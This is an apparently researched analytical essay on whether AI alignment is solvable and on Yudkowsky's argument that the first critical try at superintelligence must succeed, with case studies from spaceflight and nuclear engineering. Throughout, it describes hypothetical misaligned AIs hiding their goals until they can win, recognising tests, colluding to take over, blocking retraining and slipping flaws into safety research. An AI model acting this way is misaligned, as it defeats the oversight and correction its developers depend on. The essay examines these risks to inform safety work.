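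Selection also needs variation that gets passed on, and factories that build only from checked blueprints would produce much less of it than living things do. Ellen thinks these safeguards would eventually disappear because machinery without them would spread faster. This seems plausible if many owners of self-sufficient machinery compete, but much less so if all of it is covered by one aligned system or by an agreement that people can enforce. The argument is therefore a good reason for caution about fully automated economies, but it does not show that the drift is inevitable. Even if it is, the danger it describes develops over decades or centuries, so it would rule out permanent safety but not a successful first critical try.

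### Is alignment the wrong goal?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a three-part argument that depends less on superintelligence. He objects to treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once, after which development can safely resume.

Großmann first considers what a developer should aim for. People disagree about values, and their values change. AI may itself change them, for instance if years of contact with AI agents make people more willing to let machines decide things. A developer who aims for "what people want" would then be aiming for something the product changes. Good consequences are no easier to aim for, because they depend on facts that perhaps nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work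 is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same binding.

These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants an AI to pursue human values as a whole, but they matter less for the narrower aim of preventing a takeover. For example, people who disagree bitterly about acceptable speech can still agree that an AI should not seize the power grid.

Großmann then argues that alignment is unsolvable even with a fixed target. Some of his evidence concerns undecidability and worst cases, and the rest concerns training, which always optimizes a substitute for the real goal. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a second program that has learned to predict human ratings. He cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing harder for such a score first improved the model's results on a more trustworthy measure, then worsened them. He adds, as Yao does,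 that rare failures become frequent at scale.

But "not solvable" in his title means that nobody can guarantee alignment under all conditions of use. He says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that worst-case results do not rule out success in restricted settings. So he is making the "no guarantee" claim, although the title suggests impossibility. The effect of rare failures also depends on what fails, since a few attempted takeovers would be much more serious than a few bad answers a day.

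Großmann's most useful addition to the debate is his last point, that a group of aligned AIs need not be aligned as a group. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, organizations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although all the models had the same kind of ethical training. Harm can also arise when AIs make permissible actions easy to do in large numbers. An agency can handle one person sending it a hundred comments, but it can no longer function if everyone's AI does the same. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so his point is a warning rather than an established finding. It is relevant to Carlsmith's cases in which many AIs could take over together when none of them could do it alone.

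He concludes that alignment research is worth doing, but that societies should make their institutions more resilient without waiting for it. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also milder than his main claim. He wants more people and money for safety research, because AI may become safer in proportion to the effort.

### The case that a solution exists

In a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the claim "friendly AI is impossible" is too broad. It covers every mind anyone could ever design, so one counterexample would refute it. He adds that human beings are minds too, and some of them are nice. This refutes the idea that no mind can care about others, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since no human has ever had that much power over everyone else.

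Other arguments that a superintelligence can be made safe start from the advantages its designers have. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter note that people can choose a machine's goals, which nobody can do with a human employee or a rival state. With today's methods, designers have less choice than this suggests, because they select behaviour in training and then have to guess at the goals behind it. Tobias Baumann, who writes about worst-case risks from AI, argues that only one approach out of many has to work. In 2018 he put the chance of successful alignment, in the narrow sense of AIs doing what their operators intend, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him.

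Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, argued that past failures are weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable. In his experience, a cleanly stated algorithmic problem usually either gets solved within ten years or turns out to be provably impossible. Alignment has been neither solved nor proved impossible, but it has also never been stated cleanly.

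None of this implies that anyone will find a solution in time. Yudkowsky has said he would feel relaxed if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work. He thought people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But they have to discover the methods without the book, and he expects them to fail. The textbook illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it, since nobody knows whether such a book would contain any methods that work.

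Others who think the problem can be solved disagree widely about how great the danger is. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks political will and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Christiano has grown more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

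### Letting AI solve the rest

The most common plan among people who expect success is that humans don't have to write the textbook. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that they should aim for a "minimal viable product": an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to take over alignment research. Josh Clymer's *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?* and Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, both from 2025, examine the idea in detail. In outline:

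1. Developers build an AI that is about as good at safety research as the best human researchers, but too weak to take over the world.
2. They establish that it is trustworthy, meaning that it does its honest best on this work and doesn't sabotage it.
3. They run many copies at high speed, so that years of research take months.
4. The copies find out how to align a somewhat more capable AI, and how to check that it worked.
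5. That AI does the same for its successor, until one of them is a superintelligence.

This would avoid Yampolskiy's endless series of controllers. People would have to judge only the first AI, whose abilities are close to their own, and each later system would have to judge only one slightly more capable than itself.

The fourth step is the weakest, because somebody has to know that the research is right. Checking research is often easier than doing it. If an AI claims that a new training method makes models lie less, for example, people can run the experiment again. Carlsmith distinguishes such empirical work from conceptual work, which is much harder to evaluate, such as an argument that a method will still work on an AI that could take over if it wanted to. Nobody can safely test this in advance, and human experts already disagree about arguments of this kind. An AI with bad motives could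 hide a flaw in its argument, and even an honest AI could be wrong, particularly if it had learned from human ratings to write what reviewers find convincing.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. If it takes 20 generations to reach superintelligence and each has a 95% chance of passing on good motives, the whole chain has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of success. At 99% per generation, the chance is about 82%. This assumes the generations are independent, which is probably wrong in both directions. A better researcher may catch its predecessor's mistakes, but a first AI with bad motives could deliberately spoil every later step.

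The third step also needs time. An AI that speeds up safety research will usually speed up research on more capable AI too, so the plan depends on developers giving safety work enough of their computing power and waiting for the results. The plan is a plausible way for people to reach a solution they could not find themselves, but how plausible depends mostly on whether they can recognize good safety research when an AI produces it.

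### What AI researchers think

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Respondents read a description of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a capable machine may pursue a goal that doesn't quite match human values, and will try to stay switched on and gain resources to achieve it. Asked how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI, 36% answered "harder" and 21% "much harder". That is a majority of 57%, but a problem can be harder than most others in AI and still have a solution.

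The newest round dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports the results. About 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

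These figures depend on how hard respondents think alignment is, but also on whether they expect anyone to build such an AI and how they think people might misuse it. Still, anyone sure that superintelligence is coming and that none can be safe would have to answer close to 100%. About three-quarters of respondents answered less than 25%, so few of them can hold both beliefs.

It is unclear how much weight their opinions deserve. The answers are nearly two years old, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The same respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042, but expected full automation of all occupations to be possible only by 2098. Many AI researchers also know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*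 (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that only 47% knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AIs more capable than themselves.

Specialists know the arguments better, but people who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a specialist, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could want this whether or not they think a superintelligence can be made safe.

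## The argument that the first critical try must succeed

Yudkowsky believes that people could build a safe superintelligence if they had enough time and could learn from every failure. He expects a disaster because nobody will survive to learn from the failure that matters most. He made this case in his 2022 essay, then in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), because he thought other researchers kept answering an argument he had never made. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

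### The premises

The three versions together amount to roughly this:

1. If AI development continues, at some point AIs will be able to kill or disempower everyone if they try.
2. Until then, people can experiment only on AIs that could not win. An experiment on an AI that could win is already the real thing, because a bad enough result would leave nobody to read it.
3. The first AIs that could win will differ from all earlier ones in ways that affect how they behave.
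4. So whatever keeps them safe has to work in conditions where nobody has tested it.
5. If it fails badly enough, nobody gets to fix it and try again.
6. When people attempt something hard that they understand poorly, their first ideas usually fail in real use, even after passing easier tests.
7. Nobody understands AI well enough to expect an exception, so with anything like present methods the first critical try will probably fail.

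Steps 1 to 5 establish only that the first critical try has to succeed, so someone could accept all five and still be optimistic. The prediction of failure comes from steps 6 and 7. Yudkowsky supports these mainly with cases from engineering and war, such as two lost Mars probes and the Maginot Line, the French border forts that did not stop the German invasion of 1940. Kraus (2025) writes in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that the book draws similar lessons from nuclear reactors and computer security.

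For step 7, *Irretrievability* also gives an imaginary example in which someone asks aerospace engineers to use their careful procedures to make a highly contagious virus that stops people from ageing. The engineers would refuse, because their procedures help a design work in practice when there are well-understood reasons why it ought to work, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is in the same position, except that scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

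"Succeed" has a modest meaning here. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also grants that some mistakes with a superintelligence would be survivable, and that the single attempt can include many smaller tries. A shoe company can try many designs, but if the money runs out, its founders usually can't start the company again. Likewise, AI developers can retrain a model a hundred times before it becomes dangerous, and all this practice is part of one attempt.

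One commenter on the essay asked whether "one shot" means anything more than "irreversible". Extinction is always irreversible, so in that sense humanity has one shot at every threat to its existence, including an asteroid. Another commenter answered that an asteroid is usually more like a deadline. If it is due in ten years, people can launch a mission and, if that misses, launch a better one. A try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries, as launching a superintelligence might. Extra warning of an asteroid therefore allows more attempts to deflect it, while extra time before the first critical try allows only more preparation for that try.

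### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

Most of the disagreement begins at step 3. To defend it, Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether to trust them with a billion. A thief who wants a fortune will return the ten dollars, because keeping them would gain him almost nothing and lose him his chance at the billion. To steal the billion later, he only has to be able to tell the two situations apart, even if he has become no cleverer or greedier since the first loan.

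Suppose that 10 out of 100 borrowers are thieves, and that half of the thieves are too impulsive to return even ten dollars. Testing everyone with a ten-dollar loan leaves 95 borrowers, of whom 5 are thieves, so the share of thieves drops from 10% to about 5%. Repeating the test doesn't lower the share further, because the remaining thieves are patient and return the ten dollars every time. Similarly, developers can learn a lot from weak AIs that make clumsy attempts to escape, but those attempts are poor evidence about an AI that would wait.

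People do sometimes trust each other with a billion dollars. They rely partly on auditors, courts and second signatures, which are forms of control, and an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition defeat those. But developers, unlike lenders, can give many copies of the same AI a fake chance to steal the billion and see whether they take it. This works only if the AI believes the chance is real.

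Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers this a huge difference between AI alignment and almost every other kind of engineering. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, he asks readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software contains a switch. The switch is on during every test and off only when live astronauts are aboard, and it affects many other parts of the program that nobody can read. No number of perfect test flights would show what happens with the switch off. An AI that can recognize a test has something like this switch.

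Kokotajlo adds that an honest AI might also behave differently in the critical case. Its developers will probably have changed its training in several ways at once, after only basic checks of each change. Once thousands of copies are doing research together, they will also encounter ideas and arguments that no test contained, and some of these might change their goals. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a city could not choose a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves, partly because the boy knows that people are watching and partly because his brain will be different when he grows up.

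Some problems may also not exist yet in weaker systems. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave deliberate deception of the programmers as an example of a problem that appears only in capable AIs. If deception comes about halfway in the order in which problems appear, about half of them will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weak models, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find fixes that still work once AIs are dangerous. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a more everyday version of this difficulty, in which some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker ones to justify measuring.

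### What a clean test record leaves out

This invented example illustrates why more testing may not help much. Suppose developers test a safeguard 300 times without a failure. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, as long as conditions stay the same. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the change from the tests to the first critical try breaks the safeguard completely. If we assume an unbroken safeguard fails 1% of the time, the total risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.307, or about 31%.

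With 30,000 clean tests instead of 300, the 1% becomes 0.01%, but the total risk only drops to about 30%. Cutting the chance that the change breaks the safeguard from 30% to 15% lowers the total to about 16%, even with the original 300 tests. So once the ordinary failure rate is low, developers reduce the risk far more by making the tests resemble the real case, or by finding safeguards that don't depend on that resemblance, than by repeating the tests they already have.

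Yudkowsky says that distribution shift throws all mathematical guarantees "out the window". He is right about guarantees that assume unchanged conditions, but the 300 tests still rule out safeguards that often fail under easy conditions. The tests cannot provide the 30%, and nobody has a good way to measure that number for a superintelligence.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI optimizes a substitute for what people really value. Catastrophe remains possible in the model under a wide class of alignment tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. This supports the claim that an AI could pass good tests and still be disastrous. Calculating how likely that is would require assumptions about how probable each substitute goal is, which the model does not include. The result is therefore consistent with both an optimist's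 estimate of 1% and a pessimist's estimate of 90%.

### Could people avoid a first critical try?

Carlsmith finds step 1 less obvious than it looks, because whether people can prevent AIs from ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on which of four kinds of advantage is meant.

| Kind of advantage | What it takes for humans to lose | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
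|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Feasible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of agents try to take over together | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others; preventing communication between them would help |
| Short-term correlation | Enough agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because cutting off communication is not enough |
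| Long-term correlation | Enough agents seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

AIs that restrain one another do not automatically gain a coordination advantage, but Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably gain one eventually if development continues unabated. Such an advantage might be less dangerous than a unilateral one, since it takes more than one bad agent to use it. Suppose each of four agents independently has a 10% chance of being willing to take over. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 34%. If all four have to join in, the chance that all are willing is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. But if the four are copies of one model with the same motives, that chance is 10%. Spreading power over many AIs therefore helps much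 more if they come from different developers and training methods, though even then they might share the same flaw.

The agents don't need to plan together, either. According to Carlsmith, one agent's visible attempt to seize power could tempt others to join because the chaos improves their own chances, they hope for a share of the spoils, or they fear that a crackdown would leave them worse off. A rebellion could therefore spread even if people had prevented all communication between the AIs.

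Carlsmith thinks people can perhaps avoid a first critical try by a single AI, but will find it harder to avoid one altogether. He does not conclude that disaster is likely, because a critical try is only as worrying as failure is likely. Running a small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try in the sense that an eruption could end humanity, but we may already have evidence that an eruption is extremely unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar but less dangerous conditions. For AI, Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether such practice works, since the AIs might actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

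The probability of disaster also depends on how alignment fails. One commenter on *Irretrievability* distinguishes an AI that schemes to seize power from one that merely cheats to get a high score or pursues a confused version of its task. The second kind of failure could do serious damage without ending humanity, and people could learn from it. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence with wrong goals of any kind to have reasons to remove people. If he is wrong, many failed first tries would not be critical.

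### How much can people learn beforehand?

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objected that Yudkowsky often moved from this to a different claim, that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that point. Christiano expected them to learn a lot, as they do in ordinary research and development, partly because they already have toy models of alignment failures. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, had privately written down a similar objection. He thought that talk of a first critical try plays down the value of trial and error on non-critical tries. For instance, AIs might start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

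Yudkowsky replies that he never claimed people could learn nothing, or that they had to work everything out from theory. His 2022 essay does say that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He writes that NASA learned from its earlier probes but "had not learned enough" to get the Mars Observer to Mars. A commenter who took his side gave an everyday example. If Alice asks whether a gallery will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, Bob does not answer her by explaining that selling paintings brings in money, because she needs to know how much it will bring in.

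The reply removes a misunderstanding, but several critics had not misunderstood. One of them wrote under *Irretrievability* that the dispute has to be a quantitative one, about how much of what people learn from weak systems transfers to the dangerous ones, and that the essay contains no argument that could settle the amount. Marks agreed and restated his own view. At each level of AI capability, he thinks, there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. It depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs, including:

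- research on alignment and control
- making the world harder to attack
- getting the weaker AIs themselves to do useful work, such as alignment research.

How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks expects such work to reduce the danger substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky often describes ways it could fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to think it would succeed.

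So both camps accept that the first critical try must succeed and that practice has some value. They disagree about how many differences between practice and reality will matter, and how likely any one of them is to be fatal. Even if they agreed on the list of differences, their estimates of the total risk could be far apart. Suppose, again as an illustration, that there are ten important differences, each with an independent chance of defeating the safeguards. If that chance is 1%, the total risk is about 10%. If it is 20%, the total risk is about 89%.

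Yudkowsky thinks the change from a harmless AI to a superintelligence is obviously greater than the change from a test chamber on Earth to space. He is very probably right, since engineers understood the conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. But the size of a change doesn't determine whether a particular safeguard still works afterwards. A calculator program still adds correctly on a computer a million times faster, and a fault as small as a leaking valve can destroy a spacecraft. The comparison with space probes is therefore little help in predicting which properties of an AI will survive a large increase in capability, which is what people need to know.

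In a 2016 exchange with someone who expected machine learning to solve these problems, Yudkowsky worried that nobody could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems went wrong, the other side could say that systems with more predictive power would do better. Even if that was right, he feared the world might end first. A pessimist can protect their view just as easily by saying that good behaviour in weak systems is what one would see before a disaster. Experiments can narrow the disagreement only if both sides say in advance which results would change their minds.

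### Does gradual progress help?

The online supplement to the book rejects the idea that if AI improves in small steps, lessons from earlier models may always apply to later ones. According to Kraus, it says that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Trusting old methods with the second kind of AI would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain clearly why they expect such a sharp change. He suspects they assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence leapt ahead of chimpanzee intelligence. Without a leap, he argues, a step-by-step approach could keep working.

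Yudkowsky's main reply in *Irretrievability* is that a gradual process can still be too fast. In 1940, German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its forts in between. Another commenter suggests comparing how quickly a system goes off course with how quickly people can notice and correct this. On this view, gradual progress helps if it is slow enough. If the dangerous stage lasted several years, governments might have time to agree to ban training more powerful models.

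Speed is only part of the problem. Another commenter imagines a physicist who fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the explosive yield, then one with two tenths, and so on would not help, because every test would go well until the one that killed everybody. Small steps reduce the risk only when the earlier ones give some warning. Engineers can learn from loading a bridge gradually because it bends measurably before it breaks.

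This also weakens Kraus's objection. He is right that a sudden jump in capability is far from certain, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Suppose an AI's chance of winning rises smoothly from 1% to 99% over several years. If it wants power and is patient, it will behave well until the odds look good enough, and then its behaviour will change abruptly even though its abilities grew gradually. But waiting is risky, because its developers may replace it with a model that has different goals. That gives some misaligned AIs a reason to act early, when they will probably fail and people can learn from the failure. Gradual progress is therefore most useful if misaligned AIs are impatient or bad at hiding their goals.

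### Could several AIs keep one another in check?

Another common reply is that there will be many superintelligences, and if one goes rogue, the others will stop it to protect the order they all live under. Yudkowsky first answers that this is a plan for surviving the critical try. There is still a critical try, he argues, because if the plan fails, everyone dies and nobody can try again. He compares the plan to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't make it weightless.

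This is correct about the system as a whole, but it understates what the plan could achieve. If the other AIs reliably stop any single rogue, one AI's failure is no longer critical, and people can study it and repair the next model. A failure would still be critical if it affected most of the AIs at once.

Yudkowsky's second answer is that misalignment would affect most of the AIs. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, he argues, none of them will care about people. They would be clever enough to agree on how to divide the world among themselves, and would have no reason to leave anything for humans. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. A conspiracy can fail if one well-placed member reports it in time. Having several AIs would therefore be a real safeguard if developers align a good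 share of them, but a weak one if the same training method has failed in the same way for all of them.

A reader of the essay asked whether the AI faces the same problem as humanity, since its first takeover attempt would also have to succeed, with no chance to rehearse and against an opponent nobody has ever fought in this way. This is a good point about the first AIs that are barely able to win. Another commenter added that both sides in every war get only one attempt and one of them often succeeds, so having a single attempt does not by itself make failure likely. The likelihood of failure depends on how hard the task is and how much conditions have changed since the last practice.

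However, an AI can try again if its attempt fails and nobody notices, whereas humans cannot come back from extinction. An attempt could also fail for the AI and still kill everyone, for example if it released a deadly pathogen but then could not keep its own power stations running. One commenter guessed that the AIs might get between ten and a thousand tries. Early failures might even mislead people, if companies treated them as ordinary security problems and fixed only the hole through which the AI had escaped.

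### More than one critical try

Kokotajlo, in his comment on *Irretrievability*, says that the more a try differs from everything before it, the more of a first try it is. He calls a try critical if its failure would be unacceptable. He expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. If each try has a two-thirds chance of success, two independent tries have only a 4/9 chance of both succeeding, so at least one failure is more likely than not.

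He then adds further problems: developers' poor understanding of AI, secrecy between companies, a bias towards optimism, and competition. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep racing as they do now. He admits he has no good quantitative method for this estimate. His overall estimate of doom is lower because people might agree on rules that slow the race. The calculation with two tries also assumes that the tries are independent.

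Yudkowsky does not think the series has to continue forever. In a reply under his essay, he writes that a superintelligence above some threshold can easily align its successor. He would also count it as a victory if a less capable group of AIs could stabilize the world and were wise enough to notice that they could not yet align the next system.

Kokotajlo sees two ways to make a future try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by running massive, realistic tests in very similar situations, without letting the AI recognize them as tests. They can also keep it from being critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, and by paying AIs to cooperate, so that a failure is not catastrophic, or is at least less likely to be. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, he writes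 that if researchers could see an AI's plans in time, a critical failure would become an ordinary one. A commenter replied that the company might then keep going anyway, because a competitor would otherwise catch up.

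## How often first attempts succeed when they cannot be repaired

Yudkowsky supports his prediction of failure with projects that went wrong, but a critic could answer with just as many that went right. Counting every attempt in a class gives a fairer estimate of how often people succeed. Individual cases are still useful because investigators have often worked out why a project failed or succeeded.

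### Two lost spacecraft

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. The project required 90 days of data from the lander, according to a NASA history reproduced on Solar Views, and the lander worked for more than six years. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out, so engineers sent it a new charging routine. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, dates the transmission to 19 November, while NASA gives 11 November. The new routine overwrote the part of the computer's memory that kept the antenna pointed at Earth, and engineers lost contact with the lander.

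The engineers had designed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received nothing for about two months. But they had designed this backup for a broken receiver, and it relied on the antenna program they had now overwritten. One of the two receivers had already failed, and the other could receive signals from Earth only through that antenna. The engineers gave up after trying for four months to restore contact.

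Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to show that a mistake can destroy the means of correcting mistakes. The same could happen to a company that plans to retrain a misbehaving AI, if the AI can block the retraining. But Viking 1 is poor evidence that first attempts fail, since it had lasted about 25 times as long as required by the time of the mistake.

In August 1993, three days before Mars Observer was due to enter orbit around Mars, the spacecraft had to pressurize its fuel tanks. Controllers had it switch off its transmitter for a few minutes to protect the transmitter from the shock, and they never heard from the spacecraft again. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) examined about 60 possible causes but found no conclusive evidence for any of them.

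They thought the most probable cause was a leak. Over eleven months, some of the oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had seeped past its valves into cold pipes. Pressurizing the tanks then pushed it into the fuel lines, where the two chemicals burn on contact. Tests suggested that one or two grams could have got through even if the valves had no fault. Burning less than a tenth of a gram could release enough heat to melt a centimetre of pipe. (Yudkowsky says the explosion came when the engine restarted, but the engine was not due to fire for almost three days.)

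The builders had adapted the spacecraft from satellites designed to orbit Earth. The investigators criticized them for relying too much on parts and procedures that had worked on those satellites, although a flight to Mars was fundamentally different. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), nobody at the contractor, the laboratory running the mission or NASA headquarters questioned NASA's decision to delay the pressurization. The project manager later said that "probably all of us" had done too little analysis of the new condition the delay created.

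Engineers measured the leak on Earth within months of the accident, and they could have done so before the launch. So the case shows how easily good engineers overlook a difference between old and new conditions. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that some of the important tests of a superintelligence are impossible to run beforehand.

### A bomb and a reactor

In March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, but it was 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium readily takes part in fusion. The rest was lithium-7. The designers expected it to do nothing, but it also produced tritium, far faster than they had thought possible (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*).

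Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and the military had to evacuate three atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. A hydrogen bomb had worked in 1952, but it used liquid deuterium as fuel, so that test could not reveal the mistake about lithium.

Reactors of the same type had run for years before the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, so it was not a first attempt. It happened during a safety test, with the reactor in an unusual state. A nuclear reactor is controllable because roughly half a percent of its neutrons appear seconds later than the others. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last by less than this share, the power rises slowly enough for people to react, but above that it can multiply many times within a second.

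At Chernobyl, steam in the cooling channels increased the surplus. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Neutron kinetics*, the steam content jumped from a few percent to about 50%, and each percentage point added about 0.03% to the surplus. That makes roughly 1.4%, more than twice the share of late neutrons. The control rods made things worse because they had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the reactor and briefly strengthened the reaction there. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), advisers to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, attributed the accident largely to the effect of steam and the design of the rods.

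Specialists knew about the problem with the rods before the Chernobyl accident. A Soviet letter translated on Forgotten Chernobyl describes measurements made during the start-up of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which showed that the reaction grew stronger as rods began to move in from their highest position. Lowering 24 emergency rods added reactivity equal to about 3% of the delayed neutron fraction, a small amount under normal conditions. Engineers had earlier measured slightly smaller effects at Chernobyl's unit 3 and at unit 4, which later exploded.

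Following an existing rule would also have helped. After an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, the regulations required operators to shut down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff there thought the rule was meant to spread the power evenly. He had his own conduct to defend, but if he is right, they did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown itself dangerous, even though others had already measured that danger.

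### Three successes

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. They had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite, too small to sustain a reaction, and measured how neutrons multiplied in them. They then built the full pile layer by layer, counting neutrons as they went, and correctly predicted when it would be large enough. Each generation of neutrons in it was only about 0.06% larger than the last. That surplus was roughly a tenth of the share of neutrons that are released with a delay, so the power rose slowly. They let it reach about half a watt before pushing the control rods back in. Fermi had a good theory, a wide margin, and neutron counts that clearly showed when the pile was approaching the critical size.

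The other wartime case is closer to the AI problem, because an error could have killed everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first explosion.

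They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than was likely, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could make the air. They admitted that they lacked good measurements and recommended more work.

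Nobody could safely test whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists had to rely on calculation. They made it more reliable by assuming the worst about what they didn't know, but this protects only against uncertainties that somebody has thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo also relied on a calculation, which was wrong because they misjudged a lithium reaction. Nielsen writes that he is glad the mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

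The first crewed moon landing, in July 1969, came after a series of rehearsals. Between 1966 and 1968, five of the seven Surveyor probes landed softly, which showed that the ground would support a spacecraft. Apollo 8 carried people around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the landing craft in orbit around Earth, and Apollo 10 took it to within about 15 km of the lunar surface. The steps that crews had not yet tried were the final descent, the landing and the take-off.

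Controllers had also practised for failures. In a simulation a few weeks earlier, they had called off a landing because of a harmless computer alarm. They then listed the alarms they could ignore, and when similar alarms sounded during the real descent, they told the crew to continue. Neil Armstrong later said he had put the chance of landing on that attempt at 50%, but the chance of getting home at 90%. For most of the descent, the crew could have abandoned the landing and returned to orbit.

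### The base rates

No official list covers every kind of first attempt, and the numbers depend on what counts as a new rocket or a success. In the counts below, an upgraded version of a rocket is not a new rocket, and a Mars mission is a success only if its main spacecraft reached Mars and did most of its job.

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| New American rockets, first try at reaching orbit or the Moon, 1957–1960 | 12 | 3 |
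| New medium and large American rockets from experienced organizations, first flight, 2002–2024 | 7 | 6 |
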